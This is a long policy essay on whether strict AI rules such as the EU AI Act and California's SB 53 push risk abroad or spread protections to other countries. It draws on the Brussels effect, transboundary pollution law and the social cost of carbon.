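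The EU's recent ban on apps that digitally undress people could provide a test of whether strict regulation pushes risk into other markets. According to Mondaq's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, the ban covers companies that provide or deploy such systems. If the usual definitions apply, a European seller could block customers in the EU and keep serving those outside it. Researchers could compare the seller's advertising and traffic outside the EU before and after the ban, using similar apps from non-EU sellers as a control group.

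Leakage could also undermine an export ban. Suppose a ban stopped European sales that would have led to 40 harms abroad, but suppliers elsewhere filled 90% of the orders with equally harmful systems. The ban would prevent only 4 harms. Advocates could reply that European companies shouldn't profit from abuse even if others would, but that argument is about complicity and doesn't depend on how much harm the ban prevents.

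### Do American companies use Chinese open-weight models to avoid regulation?

Price is a likelier reason for companies to choose Chinese models than strict American rules. If the rules were the reason, the shift would be a clear case of displacement. A company can run an open-weight model itself or rent it cheaply from a hosting service, and adapt it to its own work.

American regulation gives these companies little reason to switch. California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, so a retailer in Ohio has no duties under it to escape by replacing Claude with a Chinese model. Regulation could still affect the retailer indirectly, by making American models more expensive or more likely to refuse harmless requests. But publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents cost very little compared with developing a frontier model.

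Government action can also make open-weight models more attractive by making access to hosted models less certain. The June 2026 export order cut off Anthropic's American customers too. A business that depends on a hosted model has to worry about another cutoff, whereas nobody can switch off a copy on its own server. Some companies may choose open-weight models partly for this reason, though the order isn't evidence of how many have done so.

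The leakage rate counts only harm that a rule caused, so it depends on why companies switch to Chinese models. Any harm from weaker safeguards counts if companies switch because of a rule, but not if they switch because Chinese models are cheaper, since that harm would have occurred without regulation. The rate could exceed 100% because the safeguards on some older Chinese models are easy to overcome.

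Measuring the effect would be harder for AI than it was for adult websites. Brown and colleagues could compare states because Pornhub closed in only some of them. AI developers mostly offer the same models at the same prices throughout the United States, so a California law that raised the price of a model would raise it in Ohio too, and researchers would have no unaffected American companies to compare against.

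## Do strict rules also protect people in other countries?

Strict rules in one market can make people elsewhere safer, because a company may find it cheaper to sell one compliant product everywhere than to maintain two versions. With AI models, this is most likely when the protection is built into the model, since a developer can easily limit a filter or a label to one market. So far there is little direct evidence that a developer adopted a safeguard because of the EU's AI Act and also used it outside Europe.

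### Bradford's theory

Legal scholars call the spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect." Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can cause this spread without international institutions or the cooperation of other governments.

EU rules can spread de facto, when companies follow them in other markets although no law there requires it, or de jure, when other governments adopt similar laws. De facto spread can lead to de jure spread, because a company that already follows EU rules everywhere has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, so that its local competitors face the same costs. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, adds that EU laws make convenient templates because they are detailed, exist in many languages, and let a country with few specialists rely on the work of a larger regulator.

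A de facto effect requires five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies can't afford to leave it.
- The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- The rules are stricter than those of other countries.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and not to something mobile, such as capital.
- Companies can't cheaply divide their products or conduct between markets.

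The last condition matters most to the theory because it explains why companies follow one standard worldwide in some cases and take advantage of laxer rules in others. Legal, technical or economic obstacles can keep a company from dividing a product by market. Two multinationals can't merge in some countries and stay separate in others, so one strict regulator can stop the whole deal. Privacy protection built into a product's basic design is technically hard to remove for one market. Even if a company could make two versions, the second may cost more than it earns. Bradford notes that some companies also worry about their reputation if they protect Europeans better than their other customers.

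### Do general-purpose models meet the conditions?

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that the EU accounts for 5% to 20% of worldwide AI spending. That is probably enough to keep most developers in the EU market. But at least 80% of spending is elsewhere, so a rule that deters customers costs a developer much more if it applies the rule worldwide.

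The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is harder to judge. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, point to its decades of experience with product safety and its recruitment of AI experts. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act in force since July 27, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can now inspect these companies' premises in the EU and impose recurring penalties on those that obstruct an investigation. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission faces criticism in Europe for the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

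The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models seem stricter than those elsewhere. Almada and Radu reached that view in February 2024, and it still holds when the Act is compared with California's SB 53, which sets no maximum level of risk. But for most everyday AI systems, the Act requires little more than disclosure, and some countries have proposed requiring more.

Developers can't escape the Act by moving their offices, and they have little say in whether a model counts as a systemic risk, because that depends on a computing threshold or a Commission decision. But Europeans who want a different chatbot can use a VPN or download an open-weight model, which is easier than importing a forbidden kind of car. The fourth condition therefore fits AI less well than it fits cars or food, at least where good substitutes exist.

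### What travels with the model

Whether a company can offer different versions of a model in different markets depends on how early in development the versions have to diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". If a rule requires different training data, the company has to repeat most of the work to make a second version. Late changes take little work. Tesla, for example, responded to a 2018 revision of European driver-assistance rules by limiting Autopilot in Europe through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

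Siegmann and Anderljung compare the profits a company would make outside the EU with one version and with two. In simplified form, the company sells the EU version everywhere if:

sales lost abroad + extra running costs abroad < cost of a second version

The right-hand side includes duplicate development, separate paperwork and the cost of working out which customers should get which version.

Suppose stricter refusals would cost a developer $20 million a year in sales outside Europe but add no running costs. If the refusals are part of the model, and a separate version would cost $50 million a year to train, test and maintain, everyone gets the stricter model. If a filter produces the same refusals, switching it off outside Europe might cost $1 million, leaving the developer $19 million better off.

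The same reasoning gives different answers for the measures that a developer might take to comply with the Act:

| Measure | Cost of limiting it to the EU | Does it reach people abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Very high, because the developer must train a second model | Very likely |
| Training the model to refuse | Moderate, because this training comes late | Probably |
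| Testing for dangerous capabilities | None, but the developer has already paid for the test | The knowledge does; the response may not |
| Filtering requests and answers | Low | Only if the company chooses |
| Employing people to review suspected abuse | Low, and the company saves on staff | Less likely |
| Labeling AI output | Low | Possibly, if customers value it |
| Reporting incidents to the AI Office | None | Not directly |

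Staff costs grow with the number of users, whereas a model needs safety training only once. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report that put the number of Facebook's content moderators at 15,000 to 35,000. A developer that needed that many reviewers would have a strong reason to employ them only where the law required it.

Safeguards in a model can also spread through other companies' products. Almada and Radu observe that most AI companies build on components or complete models from a few large suppliers, and that smaller companies can't produce European versions of these. A start-up in Nairobi that rents an American model therefore gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it, but if the model is open-weight, the start-up can remove them with further training.

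### The 2022 forecast and its record

Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast two years before the Act entered into force. They worked from the Commission's first proposal, which had no rules for general-purpose models, so they had to guess whether the final law would cover such models.

| Part of the Act | Forecast for companies' conduct abroad | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | Likely for some, especially medical devices | Too early; the main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
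| General-purpose models | Likely for some, if the Act covered them and compliance required early changes | The Act covers them and most leading Western developers signed the Code; the effect abroad is unproven |
| Disclosure and labels | Weak, unless customers came to see labels as a mark of quality | Many companies signed a labeling code; whether they label content elsewhere is unclear |
| Prohibitions | Little | Companies may still export most banned systems |

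The forecast was right that the outcome would differ between parts of the Act. Its main prediction, that some companies would apply the rules abroad, is much harder to check.

Euronews reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach". It found no Chinese companies on the first list. The European Commission's later list includes Anthropic but still not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

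Signing the EU code of practice is evidence that a company intends to comply in Europe, but it is little evidence of what the company will do in other markets. Companies had a reason to sign that was unrelated to those markets, since signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta has to comply with the Act even without signing, but it can also withhold products from Europe, as it did when it excluded Europeans from the license for Llama 4's image-reading models.

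The safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind don't limit the severe harms they cover to one country, which suggests that each company uses a single process for all its markets. But Anthropic published its first version in 2023, before the EU adopted the Act, and OpenAI's current approach also predates the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code. This could mean that European rules shaped the company's practice, or that the Code included much of what OpenAI already did. Only the first would be a Brussels effect. Since January 2026, California has also required published frameworks, which makes the EU's influence even harder to isolate.

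Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is the usual example of strict rules protecting people in other countries, but companies extended its protections unevenly. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 thesis which found that 58% of popular websites let Americans both delete their data and take it elsewhere. Some of those websites might have done so without the GDPR.

Anthropic added a new classifier for all users after the US export order of June 2026, a clear case of one government's action changing a safeguard for everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because American rules would probably be less strict. The classifier is a filter, so Anthropic could have limited it to some countries. A company may therefore decide to protect all its users even when it could easily protect only some.

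### Which countries copied the Act?

Siegmann and Anderljung expected some governments to adopt similar laws. They thought China was more likely to do so than the US federal government because China had often borrowed from European legislation. But China regulated generative AI differently, through interim measures that focused on content and took effect a year before the AI Act entered into force.

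South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer to the European law, since it also has a computing threshold and applies to foreign companies. The resemblance may reflect European influence, but two governments facing the same technology can also arrive at similar rules independently.

The Elcano Royal Institute describes mixed reactions to the Act outside Europe. India looks to it for ideas such as ranking systems by risk and requiring human oversight. In South Africa, some civil society groups worry about following European digital rules uncritically. Opinion polls in the United States suggest public support for a similar law, but the Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

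Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to have only limited reach as a global standard. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, considers experimentalist governance as a different account of the Act's role. In this account, regulators pursue broad goals in different ways and learn from each other's results. India's selective borrowing fits this account better than it fits the export of a finished law.

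### Is the Act a good law to copy?

Almada and Radu object that the Act could spread and still weaken the values it is meant to promote. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law. Such laws treat risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. This definition works for a machine that might crush a hand, but less well for harms that are hard to quantify or for many small intrusions that do serious damage only together.

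The Act also leaves companies and private standards bodies to turn broad legal principles into technical requirements. Almada and Radu fear that customers abroad will take compliance as proof that a system respects their rights, and that governments with too few technical staff will copy the law, including its gaps.

Most other countries can avoid the second problem because they have the power, which the EU lacked, to add laws on rights. Almada and Radu themselves think governments are less likely than companies to spread the problem. The objection is also weaker for the most dangerous uses of general-purpose models, because deaths from an engineered pathogen are easier to assess by probability and severity than a loss of privacy is. And an incomplete AI law may be an improvement for a country that would otherwise have none.

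The Elcano Royal Institute looked for gaps by comparing the Act with nine kinds of malicious use:

| Coverage in the Act | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| No direct coverage | Biological and chemical weapons; AI that someone deliberately sets loose with destructive goals; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |
| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud; cyberattacks |
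| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

Many of these gaps are deliberate. Fraud and cyberattacks were already crimes in Europe, and the Digital Services Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and competition rules deal with other parts of the problem. A country that copied only the AI Act would have the same gaps without the laws that fill them. The Elcano Royal Institute doubts that many countries want to import the whole set of laws.

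The Code of Practice addresses part of this criticism by requiring every signatory to assess four risks, which include biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. But a parliament that translated the Act and ignored the Code would miss this requirement. Most countries also have their own laws against fraud and hacking, although these vary in quality and enforcement.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

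Before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, the Elcano Royal Institute warned that the proposal would narrow the Act and damage its reputation. The final text partly supports this warning. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for systems that are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. It also gave companies whose content generators were already on the market until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output. Foreign governments that want to see whether the Act works will have to wait longer.

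The amendments also made the Act stricter in one of the areas that the institute had criticized. Since December 2, 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as systems without adequate safeguards whose design foreseeably and reproducibly leads to such images. Developers of ordinary image generators therefore have to take precautions.

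Siegmann and Anderljung thought this kind of prohibition might spread after all, because a company can adjust its product instead of withdrawing it. If the developer retrains the model, women in Kenya may benefit as much as women in Belgium, but if it adds a filter only for European users, a man in Kenya can still make a fake nude from a neighbor's photograph. The ban has applied for only a few days, so there is no evidence yet on which response companies prefer.

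### American opposition

When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, the US administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. The disagreement has since widened. Uuk reports that President Trump dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax", while the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement. The EU has also backed an initiative by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety.

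In Bradford's theory, a de facto effect depends on companies, so it can occur even when governments disagree. A developer in San Francisco may keep its European safeguards at home because doing so is cheaper, even if the White House opposes them.

But American pressure could still matter if it made the Commission hesitate to enforce the Act, because a company has no reason to apply a rule in other countries if it can ignore that rule in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has so far continued to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has not yet had to show that it would restrict a leading American model over Washington's objections.

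### Laws designed to work abroad

The Brussels effect was largely a by-product of rules that the EU wrote for its own market, but a government can also plan for foreign effects from the start. When the British government was preparing a law on the most capable models, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommended this approach in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They hoped for a "London effect", in which British rules would influence foreign developers by setting a good example and making compliance attractive.

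The UK has a smaller market than the EU, so it has less power to make developers choose between complying and leaving. Its main advantage is expertise. Caputo and colleagues called the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, the world leader in testing advanced models. They suggested that it offer free tests and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, who might then take part voluntarily. A certificate could be useful to a developer in every market where customers trust it.

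For emergencies, Caputo and colleagues proposed a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Otherwise, Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could. Unlike the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the clause would reach developers that sell nothing in the jurisdiction it protects. But it would count only harm to the UK, so a model that could cause a disaster only in Nigeria would not trigger it.

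Siegmann and Anderljung raised the possibility of a "California effect", in which the state's AI rules shape federal law. New York and Illinois have already adopted SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. And once a developer publishes a safety framework, anyone in the world can read it.

SB 53 requires less of developers than the EU's Code does, but it already covers people in Lagos. Companies that apply the European approach worldwide may be extending safeguards that they designed around effects on the EU.

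California's 2018 Bot Disclosure Act also gives reason for caution about whether the state's rules spread. It required some large websites to tell users when they were dealing with a bot, and some commentators predicted that other places would see the same practice. Four years later, Siegmann and Anderljung could find no published evaluation of whether they had.

### What protection arrives abroad?

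Suppose country A, from the worked example, passes a rule that halves the 80 serious harms its own users cause each year. Users abroad cause another 1,800, of which people in A suffer 5%. What happens to those 1,800 depends on how the developer complies:

| Developer's response | Harm caused by users in A | Harm caused by users abroad | Harm felt in A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,800 | 170 | 1,880 |
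| Filter in A only | 40 | 1,800 | 130 | 1,840 |
| Safeguard in the model that cuts harm by 50% in A and 10% abroad | 40 | 1,620 | 121 | 1,660 |
| Safeguard in the model that cuts harm by 50% everywhere | 40 | 900 | 85 | 940 |

Even a safeguard that works poorly abroad prevents 220 harms, compared with 40 for the local filter, because many more people use the model outside A. But if it worked as well abroad as it does in A, it would prevent another 720.

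An assessment that counts only the harm caused by A's own users gives 40 for all three responses. The developer would have no reason under A's law to prefer the last one or to find out why its safeguard fails abroad. Counting all the harm felt in A would reveal at least some of the difference.

The third response is realistic, since the refusals that Llama-3.1-8B learned in training mostly disappeared in Somali. A developer that tests and repairs its model's refusals in the EU's official languages may also improve them in Somali, but it can't know without testing in Somali.

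How well a strict rule protects people in other countries also depends on the kind of harm. If a European rule leads a developer to remove dangerous virology from its training data, the rule protects everyone an epidemic could reach, even if the assessors considered only Europeans. But a European rule that doesn't require the developer to look for wrong medical advice in Swahili would not protect Kenyans from it, because the developer would have no fix to extend to Kenya.

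What a company learns from a European assessment may affect its products elsewhere, even if it applies the required safeguards only in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a company that finds a fault this way may feel obliged to fix it in other countries, particularly if an American court could later ask what the company knew. They also see a risk that companies will respond by separating their European products and risk teams, so that a fault found in Europe doesn't count as a known fault anywhere else.

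Other countries could solve part of the problem by copying the AI Act. If Kenya adopted it and replaced "Union" with "Kenya", developers would have to assess harm to Kenyans, including harm from bad advice in Swahili. But Kenya's market is far smaller than Europe's, so a developer that disliked the rule could leave without losing much revenue. Kenya could therefore enforce its own rule only weakly, while the EU's strongly enforced rule is written to protect Europeans.

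## Should a regulator count harm to people outside its territory?

A regulator should at least require an estimate of serious harm abroad. Whether it should also restrict a model because of that estimate is a harder question, and most objections to counting foreign harm are objections to such restrictions. International law on pollution already separates the two, requiring a government to assess what a factory may do to neighboring countries but giving those countries no veto.

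In the worked example, people in country A suffer 170 of the 1,880 serious harms the model causes each year. The dispute is over how A's regulator should treat the other 1,710. It could ignore them, publish the figure, inform the governments concerned, or treat them as a reason to restrict the model. The EU's AI Act counts such harm only if it affects the EU market, while California's SB 53 does not specify where harm must occur.

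### Arguments for counting only domestic harm

People in A elect the government that appoints the regulator, and their taxes pay for it. People abroad can't vote out an official who misjudges their interests. If the regulator delays a useful model in A to prevent harm in Kenya, A's residents have to wait longer for it, which they may never have agreed to. This is a good reason for officials not to widen the scope on their own, but a legislature can widen it by law. The argument from democratic mandate therefore supports leaving the choice of scope to the legislature, without showing how wide the scope should be. Even a mandate to protect voters hardly permits a regulator to let a local factory poison people downstream in another country.

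Regulators also know less about other societies. A Danish official can't easily tell how many people in Bangladesh would follow a chatbot's wrong medical advice, or how often a pharmacist would catch the mistake. But leaving foreign harm out of a total has the same effect as estimating it at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. Suppose A's regulator knows only that every million users abroad cause between 2 and 8 serious harms a year. The 360 million users abroad would then cause 720 to 2,880. Even the lower figure is nine times the 80 harms that A's own users cause.

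Respect for other countries' choices is a more serious objection. Suppose 1,000 people in a poor country have a treatable illness and can't reach a doctor. Without a chatbot, 100 of them become seriously ill. With one, 60 do, including 20 who followed its bad advice. A foreign assessor who counted only the harm the chatbot causes would count 20 victims and might keep it out of the country, leaving 40 more people seriously ill. A richer country where nearly everyone can see a doctor could reasonably reject the same chatbot, but imposing that decision on the poorer country would be paternalistic.

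The example is a reason to estimate benefits as well as harm, and to let the patients' own country decide. The regulator should still share its estimate, because a government can't make an informed choice about a risk it doesn't know about. Nor can one country accept a risk on behalf of another. Kenya may decide that a medical chatbot's benefits to Kenyans outweigh the harm from its errors, but it can't accept the risk of an engineered pathogen for Tanzanians.

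Cost is the most practical objection, since no developer could run experiments with people in 190 countries. But a regulator could require inexpensive checks for every country, such as changing the country named in a prompt, and expensive ones only where a model has many users or the possible harm is severe. An assessor also needs little local data to see that a pathogen or malicious code puts people abroad at risk. Cost therefore justifies a less detailed estimate for most countries, and perhaps an exemption for small developers.

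### Arguments for counting foreign harm

Some harm returns from abroad, such as the 90 harms that users in other countries cause in A. This is a reason to count the harm that reaches A, but not the other 1,710 victims.

Counting foreign harm can also serve a country's own interests if other countries do the same. Suppose each of ten equally large countries has one developer, whose model causes harm spread evenly over all ten. A safeguard on each model would cost the developer's country $30 million a year and prevent $100 million of harm, $10 million of it at home. A government that counts only domestic harm doesn't require the safeguard, because the $30 million cost exceeds the $10 million benefit. If all ten governments reason this way, each country saves $30 million a year but suffers $100 million of preventable harm.

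However, one government can't make the others reciprocate. If it acts alone, it pays $30 million and gets back $10 million. Most countries have no leading developer, so they can't offer any restraint in return. Reciprocity is therefore a better reason for the United States and China to count harm to each other's people than for either to count harm to Kenyans.

The argument from equal moral worth does cover Kenyans. A death in Lagos is as bad as a death in Lyon, and an assessment that counts only one of them gives the wrong total. The best reply is that governments, like parents, have special duties to their own people. But giving extra weight to residents is different from giving no weight to everyone else. If w is the weight of a foreign harm compared with a domestic one, then:

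weighted harm = harm at home + w × harm abroad

Even if harm abroad gets only a tenth of the weight of harm at home (w = 0.1), the total is 170 + 171 = 341, and harm abroad makes up about half of it. A regulator's special duties to its own people are also a better reason to help them first than to let its own companies hurt others.

The United Nations panel found that most countries lack the specialists to assess these models themselves. If the developer's home government doesn't require an estimate of harm in those countries, there may be no estimate at all. One objection is that relying on the home government keeps poorer countries dependent, and that richer countries should help them build their own institutes. Kenya's part in the joint language test shows that this is possible, but training specialists takes years and people are already using the models.

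Specialists also need access to models, and even Britain's institute did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Caputo and colleagues think it would help if evaluators and regulators gave each other safety assurances across borders, but they think no state can create such a system alone.

### The duty not to let one's territory harm others

The no-harm rule goes back to a dispute over a Canadian smelter whose fumes damaged land in the United States. In 1941, arbitrators ruled that no state may let its territory be used to cause such injury when the injury is serious and the evidence for it is clear. In 1949, after British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice ruled more generally that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

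The International Court of Justice retraced this history in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change and explained what the rule requires. A state has to use the means at its disposal to prevent significant environmental harm, which includes regulating private companies. It breaks the rule if it doesn't take enough care, not merely because harm occurs. The required care increases with the probability and severity of the harm and with the state's resources.

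States also have to seek out the scientific information they need to judge a risk. By analogy, a government couldn't easily claim ignorance of harm abroad if it had told developers in its rules not to look for it.

In the same opinion, the court held that states still have a duty to prevent harm when many countries contribute to it and their shares are hard to separate. This counters the argument an AI-producing country might make that its own developers make little difference because a fraudster can choose among many models.

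A state's duty to prevent harm abroad is settled law only for environmental damage. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, extend it to AI through the human right to life. They cite the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from "activities originating in their territory". They argue that the form of the threat doesn't matter, since courts have also applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters. Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, so the duty falls on states, which must regulate the companies.

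Proving the risk is a weak point in this argument. In policing cases, the European Court of Human Rights has asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to particular people. Regulators can seldom identify a model's victims in advance. Druzin and colleagues respond with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction when the harm could be grave and irreversible. This response works better for human extinction, their main concern, than for fraud or bad medical advice. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires.

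Even if the rule covers AI, it doesn't bind every country equally. If the developer in the worked example is based in A, A has authority over the company behind all 1,880 harms. If A is only a market, its users hurt nobody abroad, so A has little duty under this rule toward the 1,710 foreign victims. Most of the duty would therefore fall on the United States and China, where companies develop almost all leading models. The EU regulates mainly as a market, so it would need another reason to count harm in Kenya, such as people's equal moral worth.

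### How countries assess pollution that crosses a border

Governments have had a procedure for cross-border environmental harm since UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991). UNECE is the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, and the treaty is usually called the Espoo Convention, after the Finnish city where governments adopted it. It works as follows:

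1. The country planning a project notifies any country that the project may significantly harm, no later than it informs its own public.
2. The notified country says whether it wants to take part. If asked, it supplies information about the environment on its side of the border.
3. The planning country completes the assessment and shares it. People in the affected areas abroad must have the same opportunity to comment as people at home.
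4. The governments discuss alternatives, including not going ahead, and ways to reduce the harm.
5. The planning country decides, takes due account of the assessment and comments, and sends the other country its reasons.
6. If either country asks, the two decide whether to monitor the project's effects.

The second step largely answers the objection that regulators know too little about other societies, because people who know those societies supply the missing information. If the countries disagree about whether serious harm is likely, either can take the question to an inquiry commission.

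Argentina and Uruguay are not parties to the Espoo Convention, but a 1975 treaty on their shared river set out similar steps. Uruguay approved two pulp mills on its bank without following them. It gave the first mill an initial environmental permit on October 9, 2003, but didn't send Argentina the assessment until October 27 and November 7. It approved the second in February 2005 and started sending Argentina the papers for it in August. Argentina sued, and the International Court of Justice decided the case in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010).

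The International Court of Justice ruled by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. By 11 votes to 3, it found no breach of the duties to protect the river, because the evidence didn't show that the finished mill had harmed it. Argentina received a declaration of the procedural breach but no compensation, and the mill kept running.

The judgment also held that general international law now requires an environmental assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, even if no treaty requires one. Each state chooses the content of its assessment, but must complete it before the project goes ahead and monitor the effects afterward. Under the river treaty, a state could build at its own risk once the negotiation period had ended. The court found that the documents Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the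 affected people, although Uruguay had consulted people on both banks.

### What carries over to a model with no physical site?

| Element | How well it suits an AI model |
|---|---|
| Assess before the decision | Well, but few AI laws require official approval before release, so something else would have to trigger the assessment |
| Notify the countries at risk | A notice is easy to send, but nearly every country is at risk and many have nobody to evaluate it |
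| Ask those countries for local information | Well, especially about languages, health services and local scams |
| Negotiate | Poorly, because the river treaty allowed two periods of 180 days and developers update models every few months |
| Explain the decision | Well, if governments can protect dangerous details |
| Monitor the effects | Well for a hosted service, poorly for an open-weight model |

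A mill has one location, so an engineer can work out who lives downstream, but a model may have a developer in California, servers in Ireland and users nearly everywhere. The Espoo Convention applies only when the "physical origin" of a project lies at least partly in a member country other than the one affected. A data center might meet that condition, but the convention was written for the environmental effects of listed kinds of projects, including effects on human health, and not for harms such as fraud committed with a chatbot.

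The convention also excludes impacts that are "exclusively of a global nature". That exclusion made sense for a procedure between neighbors, but an AI treaty that copied the wording might cover harm to a few identifiable countries and exclude an epidemic that could reach every country.

Secrecy would also be a problem. The convention leaves national laws on commercial secrets and national security in place. Disclosing what a mill discharges into a river doesn't teach anyone how to poison it, but a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Governments would probably have to share a summary widely and the details with only a few trusted institutes.

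*Pulp Mills* shows that a government can break a duty to share information even if nobody proves any damage. This would be useful for AI, where proving damage is especially difficult. The International Court of Justice also held that information from the mills' owners couldn't replace official notice from Uruguay. Under a similar AI treaty, a government couldn't simply refer its neighbors to the developer's published safety report. But as the outcome for Argentina shows, such a duty gives other countries only information and a chance to object.

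### Views from countries that depend on others' assessments

In the *Pulp Mills* dispute, Argentina complained that Uruguay had made a decision affecting Argentines without hearing them first. Uruguay replied that a veto would let one country block a project essential to another's development. A country that uses a foreign AI model could make the first argument if nobody has assessed the model's effects on its people, and the second if a foreign regulator takes the model away.

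Some African groups, such as the South African ones wary of European digital rules, worry more about importing foreign rules than about being left out of them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for an approach centered on Africa's development. Neither position implies that developers should ignore harm to Africans. A European regulator could use the tests of safeguards in Somali, Yoruba and Amharic without telling any African government what to allow.

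Some Asian governments already decide for themselves which AI models to allow, as the Philippines and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that the countries where companies develop AI also have a legal duty to people elsewhere. Tran, using Southeast Asia as an example, points out that national courts and institutions differ widely in what they can do after a cross-border harm. People in countries with weak courts therefore have more to gain from an assessment that prevents the harm.

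A few governments, scholars and campaign groups can't represent the views of three continents. But their positions are compatible, because a country can want other countries to count harm to its people and still want to make its own decisions about that harm.

### What counting foreign harm did to the price of carbon

As the economist Arthur Fraas explains, recent U.S. administrations have disagreed on whether to count damage to the whole world or only to the United States when regulating greenhouse gases. The dispute centers on the social cost of carbon, which the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* defines as the estimated economic impact of emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiplied this figure by the tons of emissions a rule would prevent and compared the result with the rule's cost.

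The encyclopedia article *Social cost of carbon* gives estimates of about $51 a ton under President Obama, $1 to $7 in Trump's first term and more than $190 under President Biden. Geographic scope explains only part of the difference, because the administrations also used different discount rates, which convert future damage into today's money. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 7% as little more than $1.

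The main estimates for a ton emitted in 2020, in dollars of slightly different years, make it possible to separate these effects:

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | 1 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | 7 |
| Federal working group, 2021 | World | 3% | 51 |
| Federal working group, 2021 | World | 2.5% | 76 |
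| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2023 | World | 2.5% | 120 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2% | 190 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 1.5% | 340 |

At a 3% discount rate, counting harm worldwide instead of only in the United States raises the social cost of carbon from $7 to $51, or about sevenfold. Lowering the rate from 7% to 3% raises the domestic figure by about the same factor. The later rise from $51 to $190 comes partly from lower discount rates and partly from new models of climate damage, which account for the step from $76 to $120. Scope plays no part in that rise, since $51 and $190 are both global figures. The figure also increases with the year of emission, and the Institute for Policy Integrity gives $210 for 2024 at the 2% rate.

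Scope alone can therefore decide whether a rule passes. A rule that costs $20 for each ton of emissions it prevents is worthwhile at the global figure of $51 but not at the domestic figure of $7. These figures imply that Americans suffer about 14% of the damage, although a domestic figure is hard to calculate because climate damage abroad also affects Americans through trade and migration. The contrast would be similar in the worked example, where people in A suffer 9% of the model's total harm.

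Discounting would matter less for most AI harm, because fraud and cyberattacks do their damage within months or a few years. It could still matter for a catastrophe that affected future generations. AI assessments also have no equivalent of a price per ton of carbon dioxide. A ton has the same effect on the climate wherever someone emits it, whereas the harm from a chatbot conversation depends on the language, the user and the medical care available locally.

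The American government has since largely stopped estimating this cost. In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the working group that produced the estimates, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Social Cost of Carbon*, which criticizes them. In a May memo, the White House told agencies to stop putting a price on climate damage unless the law plainly requires it, Chemnick (2025) reported in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*. The White House expected such cases to be "few to none" and told agencies to count only domestic effects in them unless the law requires more, according to Argus Media.

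In February 2026, the EPA went further and repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with the vehicle standards based on it. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, one of its legal grounds was that "air pollution" in the Clean Air Act means only pollution with local or regional effects. The EPA also argued that the standards made no material difference to the dangers it had identified in 2009. By the agency's earlier figures, American vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, more than most countries did.

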